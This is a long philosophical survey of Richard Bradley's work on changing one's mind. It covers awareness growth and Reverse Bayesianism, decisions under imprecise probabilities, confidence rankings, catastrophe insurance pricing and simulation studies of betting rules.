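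One possible answer is that forming an opinion differs from changing one. A person who settles on 0.5 where she had no view goes against no earlier judgement, but she does if she then moves to 0.7 for no reason. This explains the difference, but it gives a lot of authority to opinions that may have been arbitrary, since someone who picked 0.5 on a whim would need a reason to give it up.

A stricter theory could use the Principle of Indifference, which gives each of n possibilities an initial probability of 1/n. Bradley rejects it because n depends on the language the agent uses. Rain has a probability of 1/2 if she lists "rain" and "no rain", but 1/3 if she lists "rain", "snow" and "dry". Peden also rejects the principle, but he denies that the choice of language has to be subjective, since some languages are more expressive or easier to use than others. If Peden is right, Bradley could say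 more about which beliefs are reasonable and still reject the principle.

### Making up one's mind

Bradley (2017), in *Changing Your Mind*, argues that classical Bayesian models deal fully only with revising opinions the agent already has. They can't describe her forming an opinion for the first time, because they assume she is maximally opinionated and so has one on everything. For the same reason, they can't describe her suspending judgement when two experts disagree, or retreating from a belief after discovering that the evidence for it was unreliable. Logical omniscience also rules out deliberation, in which an agent works out what to think about one prospect from her attitudes to others, because an omniscient agent would already have drawn every conclusion.

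Bradley borrows from AGM, a theory of belief change named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. AGM represents a state of belief as a consistent set of sentences. The set may leave out both a sentence and its negation, so an agent can add or remove sentences. Bradley replaces the sentences with probability functions. In his model, an agent narrows her set of functions when she forms an opinion and widens it when she suspends one. For example, if she gives a drug a 0.7 chance of working and an equally good expert says 0.3, she might widen her estimate to the interval [0.3, 0.7].

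Becoming aware of a new possibility is a different kind of change, because the agent's old functions give it no probability. Bradley distinguishes four layers of awareness. The innermost contains the prospects she is attending to. The second contains those she has an opinion about but isn't attending to, such as whether there is milk in her fridge. The third contains those she could easily consider but has formed no opinion about, such as whether most people in Kathmandu keep milk in their fridges. The outermost contains those she can't conceive of. The ancient Egyptians, for example, couldn't have had an opinion about which smartphone has the longest battery life.

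This is narrower than the book's definition, under which an agent is unaware of anything unavailable to her when she deliberates. Bradley now suggests that "unawareness" may fit only the outer layer, and that the milder cases may be better described as inattention. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, instead use a broad definition that treats a forgotten possibility and an inconceivable one alike, because neither can play a part in the agent's decision. The choice of definition matters because an agent often has information about a possibility she has overlooked, but none about one she couldn't have conceived of.

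### A third horse

Bradley begins with the case in which she has no such information. A woman believes that a race has only two entrants, Speedy and Steady, and has worked hard to estimate their chances. At the last minute she hears that a third horse is running, about which she knows nothing. Bradley applies three principles:

- **Success:** her new set of possibilities should include the third horse running and winning.
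- **Consistency:** her new beliefs should be consistent.
- **Conservatism:** she shouldn't revise any part of her beliefs unless what she has learned gives her a reason to.

Hearing about the third horse gives her no reason to change her view of Speedy's chances relative to Steady's, so the ratio between their probabilities should stay the same. Suppose she gave Speedy 0.6 and Steady 0.4, and now gives the new horse 0.2. She splits the remaining 0.8 in the old proportions, giving Speedy 0.48 and Steady 0.32. The principles don't determine how she should arrive at the 0.2. And if the horses' performance depends on how many are running, she has also gained information, so the ratio may change.

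The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø named this rule Reverse Bayesianism. If P is the agent's old probability function and P⁺ her new one, the rule for any two old prospects A and B is:

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

The third horse is a case of *expansion*, where the new possibility is incompatible with the old ones. The rule also covers *refinement*, where the agent draws a new distinction within possibilities she already had. If she gives cold, cloudy weather a probability of 0.2 and then realises that humidity matters, she should keep the total at 0.2 and divide it between humid and dry versions of that weather.

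### Mahtani's contradiction

In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) argues that this rule can give the new possibility a probability of zero. In one example, a guest is staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord, and hears someone singing in the shower. She gives Bob and the landlord a probability of 0.5 each. Since Bob is the only tenant she has thought of, she also gives "a tenant is singing" a probability of 0.5. Then it occurs to her that there might be another tenant.

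The landlord and "a tenant" were equally likely, so under Reverse Bayesianism they still are. They are also the only two possibilities, so each keeps its probability of 0.5. But the landlord and Bob were equally likely too, so Bob also keeps 0.5. "A tenant" covers both Bob and the other tenant, which leaves the other tenant with 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the guest must be certain that the new possibility is false.

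Bradley calls the objection "completely sound" and restates it abstractly to show how general it is. It also applies to his own horse-race example. Before the woman hears about the third horse, "Steady wins" and "Speedy loses" are equivalent, and both have a probability of 0.4. If she preserves the ratio between the probabilities of "Speedy wins" and "Speedy loses" when she learns of the new horse, "Speedy wins" stays at 0.6. If she also preserves the ratio between "Speedy wins" and "Steady wins", "Steady wins" stays at 0.4, which leaves no probability for the new horse winning.

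The obvious repair is to apply the rule only to specific possibilities, such as Bob and the landlord, and let broad ones like "a tenant" change. Mahtani blocks this with another example. Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and the agent believes that the tails side always shows a lion. Then she learns that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If each new possibility gets a probability of 0.2 (an invented figure), the natural results are:

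| Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shower | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 |
| Coin | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |

In the shower case, the landlord and Bob should stay equally likely. In the coin case, heads and tails should stay equally likely, so the whole 0.2 has to come from the lion's probability. The agent's initial probabilities have the same structure in both cases, so Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule will give both answers.

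### Matching old possibilities to new ones

Bradley's preferred solution comes from the philosopher Joe Roussos. Before applying Reverse Bayesianism, the agent decides which of her new possibilities corresponds to each old one. In the shower case, the old possibility "a tenant is singing" corresponds to "Bob is singing", and the other tenant is an addition. In the coin case, "tails" corresponds to "lion or Stonehenge". Once she has fixed this mapping, the rule gives the results in the table. The contradiction arose from giving "a tenant is singing" two counterparts with different probabilities.

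This removes the contradiction, but the result now depends largely on the mapping. Bradley lists three remaining tasks: restating the rule so that it takes a mapping as input, explaining why an agent should choose one mapping over another, and combining the rule with learning from evidence and inference. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, makes progress on the first two. He separates awareness revision, in which the agent settles how her old and new propositions correspond, from belief extension, in which she assigns probabilities. He proposes that she choose the mapping conservatively, preserving any earlier reasoning about the structure of her possibilities that the discovery hasn't disturbed. But he develops this only for a special case and calls it a partial proposal.

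The coin example shows why a full account may be difficult. We choose the refinement mapping because we know that the picture on a coin doesn't affect how it lands. This is a substantive belief about coins, and the agent's probabilities for heads, tails and lion don't contain it. A theory of which mapping she should use would have to draw on beliefs of this kind.

### Did the agent have an opinion all along?

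Mahtani locates the missing information in attitudes the agent already had towards the possibility she wasn't aware of. Suppose the guest learns that another tenant is in the shower. If this is her first visit and the flat looks like shared accommodation, she will be mildly surprised. If Bob and the landlord are close friends who tell her everything, and she knows their small flat well, she will be astonished. The other tenant hadn't crossed her mind in either case. Mahtani thinks the best explanation is that the guest's dispositions towards the possibility already differed between the two cases, perhaps including a disposition to bet on it at certain odds. If these dispositions amount to degrees of belief, and new evidence made her think of the other tenant, ordinary conditionalisation can handle the change.

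Bradley replies that a disposition to bet needn't reflect a belief. Someone who has never heard of a quetzal might accept an even bet on any claim about an unfamiliar thing whose name begins with "q". She would then bet at even odds that quetzals can fly. It doesn't follow that she believes this to degree 0.5, or that she should once she learns what quetzals are. Betting odds are a guide to belief only if the agent can rationally assess the bet.

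This is a strong reply for possibilities in the outer layer, but it is less convincing for the shower example. The guest can easily understand the idea of another tenant, and she knows a good deal that bears on it, but her astonishment doesn't show that she had an attitude to this particular possibility. She might be astonished because she believed that her friends told her all their news, and she could have been aware of that belief all along. Mahtani also limits her proposal. She doesn't try to explain radically new concepts, and she treats changes of belief without new evidence as a general problem for Bayesians.

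De Canson defends orthodox Bayesianism in a different way in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*. She argues that becoming aware of something always consists in drawing finer distinctions, and that the usual objections to "catch-all" propositions fail. On this approach, the woman at the races could have started with a catch-all such as "neither Speedy nor Steady wins", and a win by the third horse would be one way for it to come true. Bradley worried that an agent may have no basis for giving catch-alls a probability.

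### When a new possibility changes the old comparison

A mapping doesn't help if the new possibility is a reason to rethink the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of a man whose partner claims to be working late. He then sees her enter his best friend's house and becomes convinced that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning his surprise birthday party, which hadn't occurred to him. He now thinks an affair is less likely relative to the possibility that they are just good friends. The ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities has changed, and he doesn't seem irrational.

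They also give a counterexample for refinement. A filmgoer with poor French and German knows that her local cinema will show a thriller or a comedy in one of these languages. She then realises that the difficulty of the language matters too. She knows that the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so she expects simple language, which she associates with thrillers. A thriller now seems more likely relative to a comedy than it did before, although she has only drawn a new distinction.

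Bradley accepts that new possibilities can prompt inferences that change the old ratios, but he thinks we should model these inferences as a later step. The filmgoer first adds the new distinction while keeping her ratios, and then works out what it implies. Steele and Stefánsson consider this artificial because the later step would be an odd piece of learning with nothing to prompt it.

For the filmgoer, Bradley's description seems natural. She already had her beliefs about the owner and about thrillers, and putting them together takes thought, as it would for any agent who isn't logically omniscient. But this defence makes Reverse Bayesianism a much weaker guide, because the rule then fixes the agent's beliefs only at the moment of discovery, and she will usually make her decision after she has considered what the discovery means. Steele and Stefánsson give up on a general rule. They identify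 conditions under which the old ratios stay the same, chiefly that the discovery favours neither prospect over the other, but they don't regard this result as a substantive norm.

### Decision trees that grow

All of these rules apply after the agent has made her discovery, which may be too late. The economist Peter Hammond is more concerned with how she should choose beforehand. His *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (2026) represents a decision as a tree whose branches are the possible sequences of choices and events. The agent's tree is "truncated" because she can't follow every branch to its end, and it may become "enlivened" by growing new branches in ways she couldn't have modelled in advance. Hammond contrasts this with work by Karni and Vierø and others that assumes a single space containing every conceivable state. His agent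 has no such space, though she may know that she is unaware of some things.

Bradley's example is Odysseus and the Sirens. A naive sailor thinks he can either pass near the Sirens' island and get home early, or avoid it and get home late, so he sails near it. His decision tree lacks the branch on which he hears the Sirens sing, stays to listen and dies. The sorceress Circe tells Odysseus about this outcome and suggests two more options. He can block everyone's ears with wax, or block only the crew's and have them tie him to the mast, so that he hears the song and survives. Reverse Bayesianism would do little to help the naive sailor, because he left out an outcome rather than misjudging the ratio between two probabilities.

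In Hammond's procedure, the agent revises her decision tree after each decision. She discards the branches that are no longer possible, adds anything she has since discovered or now has time to analyse, and makes the best choice in the new tree. Where she has cut a branch short, she attaches a "subjective evaluation", her numerical estimate of how valuable the rest of the branch would prove to be if she could analyse it fully. Chess programs similarly estimate the strength of positions they can't play out to the end. She can then use these numbers to maximise expected utility in the usual way.

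Bradley and Hammond both expect the agent to work with a simplified model and revise it as she learns more. But Hammond's agent has to put a precise value on the parts of the future she understands least. A chess program can base its estimates on many simulated games, whereas the businessman in Bradley's example has no comparable evidence because his return depends on technologies nobody has thought of.

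## Choosing without precise probabilities

An agent with imprecise beliefs still has to act on them. Bradley (2017), in *Decision Making under Ambiguity*, points out that the Bayesian choice rule suits only a maximally opinionated agent. An agent with gaps in her opinions can either adopt a precise probability for the decision at hand or use a rule that works on her whole set of probability functions.

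Suppose someone offers her a bet (the numbers are invented). She gains 10 units of desirability if she wins and loses 6 if she doesn't, and refusing is worth 0. The functions in her set assign winning probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7. If the probability is p, the bet's expected value is 10p − 6(1 − p), or 16p − 6, which ranges from −1.2 to 5.2. As in the umbrella example, she has no preference.

### Two routes to a choice

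On the first route, Bradley allows her to act as if she had a precise belief. She adopts a probability, maximises expected value with it, and then sets it aside, so it doesn't affect how she later revises her real, imprecise beliefs. He considers two ways of picking the probability. Linear averaging takes the mean of the probabilities in her set. Maximum entropy picks the function that spreads probability most evenly over the possibilities, which for a simple bet means the probability closest to 0.5. If her probabilities are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, both methods give 0.5. The bet is then worth 2, and she accepts it.

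The two methods can give different results. If her probabilities ran from 0.1 to 0.5, the average would be 0.3 and she would refuse the bet, whereas maximum entropy would give 0.5 and she would accept. Maximum entropy also depends on how she divides up the possibilities, which is why Bradley rejected the Principle of Indifference. This matters less here because she uses the number only to act and doesn't adopt it as her opinion, but it can still change what she does.

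The best-known rule of the second kind is maximin expected utility. The agent finds the lowest expected value of each option across her set and picks the option whose lowest value is highest. The bet's lowest expected value is −1.2 and refusing is always worth 0, so she refuses.

Bradley (2024) surveys several less cautious rules in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*. Under one, the agent takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst expected values, giving the worst more weight the more pessimistic she is. She would then refuse the bet only if she gave the worst value more than about 81% of the weight. Other theorists recommend choosing an option whose expected value stays above some required level on every function. The bet passes this test if she can tolerate an expected loss of 2, but not if she insists on breaking even.

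Seamus Bradley finds it odd that the book spends most of its discussion of ambiguity on rules that rank every option. The theory uses imprecise beliefs partly to model incomplete preferences, and these rules disregard that incompleteness. He would prefer a permissive rule that excludes some obviously bad options and leaves the others open. The agent still has to choose, but so does someone with two equally good options, and we don't expect a principle of rationality to decide between those.

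This objection is weaker if the first route is only temporary, because the agent doesn't have to treat the ranking as her settled preference. But that doesn't explain why she needs a ranking at all. The unanimity rule is a permissive alternative, under which one option beats another only if it is better on every function in the set. In the example, this rule allows her either to bet or to refuse.

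Finding a good rule of any kind has proved difficult. In *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, Seamus Bradley (2019) argues that proposals by Sarah Moss, Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud all struggle to justify aversion to ambiguity when an agent makes a series of choices, and he concludes that the search isn't over.

### Sure loss over time

Temporary probabilities also cause trouble when an agent makes a series of choices. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) uses an argument about bets made over time to conclude that perfectly rational agents always have precise probabilities. Katie Steele (2021) makes a related argument against Bradley's proposal in *How to be imprecise and yet immune to sure loss*. She argues that an agent who adopts a new working probability at each stage can accept a set of deals that together guarantee a loss.

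An invented example shows how this happens. A trader is considering a ticket that pays $100 if a regulator approves a new drug. Before the regulator decides, a trial will either succeed or fail. The trader's set contains two probability functions:

| | Trial succeeds | Approval, if the trial succeeds | Success and approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Second function | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

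She starts by averaging the two functions, which gives a probability of 0.5 that the trial succeeds and 0.325 that it succeeds and approval follows. The probability of approval given success is therefore 0.325 ÷ 0.5 = 0.65, so she is willing to pay $65 for the ticket, provided she gets her money back if the trial fails. She is also willing to bet $7.50 at even odds that the trial will succeed.

If the trial succeeds, she updates each function and averages again. The probabilities of approval are now 0.75 and 0.25, with an average of 0.5, so she is willing to sell the ticket for $50. She has lost $15 on the ticket and won $7.50 on the trial. If the trial fails, she gets her $65 back but loses the $7.50 bet. Either way she is $7.50 poorer, although she considered each deal fair when she made it.

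The loss arises because averaging and then updating gives 0.65, while updating and then averaging gives 0.5. A method for picking a working probability satisfies External Bayesianity if the order makes no difference. Steele shows that neither linear averaging nor maximum entropy satisfies it, and recommends geometric averaging, which does. With two functions, the trader multiplies the probabilities they give to each possibility, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to one. For success followed by approval, the product is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. For success followed by rejection, it is 0.2 × 0.15, which is also 0.03. The probability of approval given success is therefore 0.5 whether she averages or updates first, so she would pay no more than $50 for the ticket and would avoid the loss.

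Bradley thinks three replies are open to him. He could adopt geometric averaging, which he says has many other advantages. He could also deny that the possibility of a sure loss is decisive. Anyone who can predict how a person's preferences will change can exploit her, but that doesn't make it rational for her to keep her old preferences. Finally, he could say that the agent can adopt one working probability for the whole decision problem and stick to it. The trader would then use 0.65 after a successful trial and wouldn't sell for $50. Her working probability would differ from the one she would get by averaging again, but Bradley thinks this hardly matters, because the evidence was never enough to determine a single number.

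Sticking to one number works only if the trader recognises her deals as parts of a single problem. If she bought the ticket without expecting a chance to resell it, she might treat the sale as a new decision and average again. Geometric averaging doesn't rely on this foresight, so it is safer for a bounded agent who wants to avoid sure losses.

### Confidence

The final chapter of the book changes the model of belief. Peden uses a coin of unknown bias to explain the difficulty that prompts this change. If someone tosses the coin 100 times and sees 50 heads and 50 tails, her probability interval for heads on the next toss should move closer to [0.5, 0.5]. Getting this result from a set of probability functions is surprisingly hard.

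Suppose the function at one end of her set assigns probabilities as if she had already seen 1 head and 99 tails, and the function at the other end as if she had seen 99 heads and 1 tail. Her interval for heads is initially [0.01, 0.99]. After the 100 balanced tosses, the lowest probability is 51/200 and the highest is 149/200, so the interval is still about [0.26, 0.75]. Under the worst-case rule, she would still reject a bet that gains her 10 if the next toss lands heads and loses her 6 if it lands tails. If her set includes functions that no evidence can shift, the interval may never narrow.

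Bradley's solution is to add confidence, a second-order attitude that ranks how firmly an agent holds her probability judgements. As Seamus Bradley describes it, the model replaces the single set of probability functions with a collection of sets ranked by confidence. In the insurance paper, these sets are nested, and the larger the set, the vaguer the judgements it supports and the more firmly the agent holds them. For example, she might have low confidence that the probability of flooding is exactly 0.25 but medium confidence that it lies between 0.2 and 0.3. The coin tosses can then increase her confidence in a narrow interval around 0.5, so she can rely on that interval in decisions where she previously needed a wide one.

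How much confidence she needs depends on the stakes. Returning to the first bet, suppose her narrow set puts the probability of winning between 0.45 and 0.55, while her wide set still runs from 0.3 to 0.7. The bet's value on each set is:

| Way of choosing | Narrow set (low stakes) | Wide set (high stakes) |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 2: accept | 2: accept |
| Worst case | 1.2: refusing is worse, so accept | −1.2: refuse |
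| Unanimity | 1.2 to 2.8: accept | −1.2 to 5.2: no preference |

She accepts the bet even under the worst-case rule if the stakes are low enough for the narrow set, but she might require the wide set and refuse if the bet were a million times larger. The unanimity rule partly meets Seamus Bradley's objection, because it gives a definite answer when she has enough confidence and leaves her preferences incomplete when she doesn't.

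Brian Hill develops the idea in more detail in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (2018). He starts from the maxim that the higher the stakes of a decision, the more confidence an agent needs in a belief before she relies on it. In his example, a doctor's best judgement is that two patients each have a two-thirds chance of having a disease. All the tests support this judgement for one patient, but the evidence about the other is contradictory. A standard Bayesian must recommend the same treatment for both, but Hill thinks the doctor could reasonably be more cautious with the second patient.

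Hill's theory has two components. The confidence ranking is the nested family of sets, which represents the agent's beliefs. The cautiousness coefficient assigns one of those sets to each decision according to its stakes, and reflects her attitudes to risk-taking under ambiguity. She can combine them with any rule for imprecise probabilities she favours, including maximin and unanimity. Separating beliefs from these attitudes is useful in public policy, where scientists can supply the ranking and policymakers can decide how cautious to be.

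Bradley makes the same division in his insurance paper, crediting Hill. But Peden reads the book as allowing an agent's beliefs to vary with context, including the stakes. On Hill's account, her beliefs stay the same when the stakes rise, but she relies on fewer of them. Hill's description seems better, since learning that a bet is for a million dollars gives her no evidence about the coin.

Hill also points out that an agent who chooses this way has to give up an assumption of standard imprecise theories, that the odds she accepts don't depend on the size of the bet. Suppose she knows only that at least 10 of the 100 balls in an urn are black and at least 20 are white. She might pay no more than $100,000 for a ticket that pays $1 million if the next ball is black, but much more than 10 cents for one that pays $1. Hill sees nothing irrational in this, and proves that his agents still avoid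 sets of simultaneous bets that guarantee a loss. Sequences of bets are more controversial, though he argues that the defences available to other non-Bayesian theories also work for his.

Neither theory gives a formula for how much confidence a given body of evidence justifies. Hill sets the question aside. Bradley says that confidence should reflect the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and perhaps the diversity of its sources, but this leaves a lot to judgement.

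### Climate models and catastrophe insurance

Climate science often has to work with this kind of evidence. Hill compares a world with a stable climate, where past records give precise forecasts, with ours, where the best estimates are much less secure. He asks whether a government should decide on flood defences in the same way in both. *Making Climate Decisions* (Bradley and Steele 2015) sets out the kinds of uncertainty that such choices involve. In 2017 and 2018, Bradley published two papers with Hill and Casey Helgeson on climate assessments and degrees of certainty. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already attaches levels of confidence to many of its findings, so the approach suits the form in which policymakers receive the science.

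*Environmental Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, by Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, reworks the approach for decisions that draw on several models at once and applies it to pricing hurricane insurance. Bradley's insurance paper explains that the industry has many models and little data for choosing between them. One assessment for Florida used 972 hurricane models. The standard database of Atlantic hurricanes that have hit the United States has only about 300 storms, about a third of them major, so it provides little evidence about which models are best. Climate change also makes past storms a less reliable guide to future ones.

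Companies that sell catastrophe models usually average them, giving more weight to those that best reproduce past events. Bradley objects that averaging makes sense only when the models have similar structural assumptions, which many don't. There are also so many ways to score the models that almost any reasonable answer could rank highest. And since the averages differ between companies, an insurer may still face a range of estimates. But if it prepared for the worst case across every plausible model, it would have to hold too much capital and charge premiums that few customers would pay.

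Bradley proposes that the insurer first choose the highest probability of ruin it will accept and how confident it wants to be of staying below that level. It then finds the smallest set of probability functions that provides the required confidence, and holds enough capital to keep the probability of ruin below the limit under every function in that set. To price a policy, it calculates the expected loss plus a charge for variability under each of these functions, and asks for at least the highest result.

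This method can give two equally risky policies different minimum prices. Suppose the best estimates of losses are the same for hurricane insurance in Florida and earthquake insurance in Pakistan, but the evidence about hurricanes is stronger. The insurer needs a wider set of functions for earthquakes to reach the same confidence, so its minimum price for earthquake cover is higher. If market prices are equal and neither policy correlates with its existing business, it should sell hurricane insurance first. An insurer that has already sold a lot of hurricane cover would have to weigh the extra ambiguity of earthquakes against the benefit of spreading its risks.

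Ambiguity can also create a reason to trade. In Bradley's example, an insurer that consults three loss models must hold about $10 million to keep its probability of ruin below 0.2%, while a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) that trusts only one of them would need $8 million. To lower the probability of ruin from 5% to 0.2%, the insurer would have to set aside an extra $7 million and the reinsurer only $5 million. Both can gain if the reinsurer covers the rarer losses that this extra money is for.

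These worked examples don't establish that insurers who follow the method do better. However, in LSE's *Managing severe uncertainty*, a case study submitted to Britain's 2021 research assessment, two science managers at the insurer AXA XL credit Bradley and Frigg with influencing how the company thinks about uncertainty. They say the company is still assessing how to implement some of the recommendations.

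### Simulated bets

Computer simulations compare decision rules more directly, at least for simple bets. In *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis compare a standard Bayesian player, called Stan, with imprecise Bayesians who used nine different decision rules. The players knew that the tosses were independent and came from one coin, but not its bias. In each game they saw four tosses and could then bet on heads, bet on tails or abstain before the fifth. The price of a ticket worth 1 if the coin landed heads varied randomly between 0 and 1, and a ticket on tails cost 1 minus that price. Players remembered all earlier tosses, and each test lasted 1,000 games. The researchers tried five coins, with probabilities of heads of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

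Stan initially treated every possible bias as equally likely and maximised expected winnings. He made the highest average profit across the five coins. Some imprecise players matched him on some coins, but none beat him on any. Stan was also the best at avoiding net losses, which is supposed to be the strength of cautious rules. Players who abstained early missed reliable winnings that would have helped offset their later losses.

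*A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions under ambiguity* (Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues, 2024) gives detailed figures from the same game, with 1,000 tests for each coin. The imprecise players began with the interval [0.01, 0.99]. Suppose 24 of the first 25 tosses land heads and a ticket on heads costs 0.55. Stan's probability of heads is 25/27, or about 0.93, so he bets on heads. The imprecise players' interval is still [0.2, 0.984]. Either bet could have a negative expected value, so the worst-case player abstains. The maximum-entropy player adopts a probability of 0.5, considers the ticket on heads overpriced, and bets on tails.

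Such mistakes add up over 1,000 games. When the coin had a 0.9 probability of heads, a player who knew this would have bet on heads in about 900 of them. Stan did so in 899 on average, and the maximum-entropy player in 835. The worst-case player abstained in about 77 games whatever the coin's bias, and earned the least of the imprecise players. The best of them was an "optimist" who put three quarters of the weight on each option's best expected value. Players who used a permissive rule and picked at random among the options it allowed ended with a net loss far more often than any others, which is a difficulty for the kind of rule Seamus Bradley prefers. Dempster–Shafer theory, the other theory in the paper's title, represents ambiguity but uses a different updating method. Its players performed almost identically to the imprecise Bayesians.

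Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues call this problem the ambiguity dilemma in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (2025). They accept that imprecise players would do better if they started with a narrower set of probability functions, but argue that a narrower set would misrepresent how little the players know at the start. They also tested a method that discards functions that predicted the evidence badly, but it didn't remove the dilemma.

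The game suits Stan because the coin's bias never changes, every test provides thousands of tosses, and no single bet can ruin anyone. The most extreme functions in the imprecise players' set also start with as much weight as 100 tosses, against 2 for Stan, so much of the gap comes from how slowly those functions respond to evidence. None of the seven rules in the detailed study adjusts the set to the stakes. Since each bet risks at most one unit, an agent who followed Bradley or Hill could use a narrow set and might play much like Stan. Hurricane insurers have far less data, and a single bad year can bankrupt them, so the results don't transfer easily to their decisions. The results do count against using a very wide set by default when good evidence arrives quickly.

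Other simulations favour imprecise beliefs when the outcome depends on what other people do. In *The evolution of ambiguous beliefs*, Galeazzi and Rich (2025) placed agents with different decision rules on a grid of randomly generated problems and let the more successful types spread. Agents with imprecise beliefs did better in games against others than in problems they faced alone. When the games rewarded coordination, these agents could do far better than those who maximised expected utility with precise probabilities.
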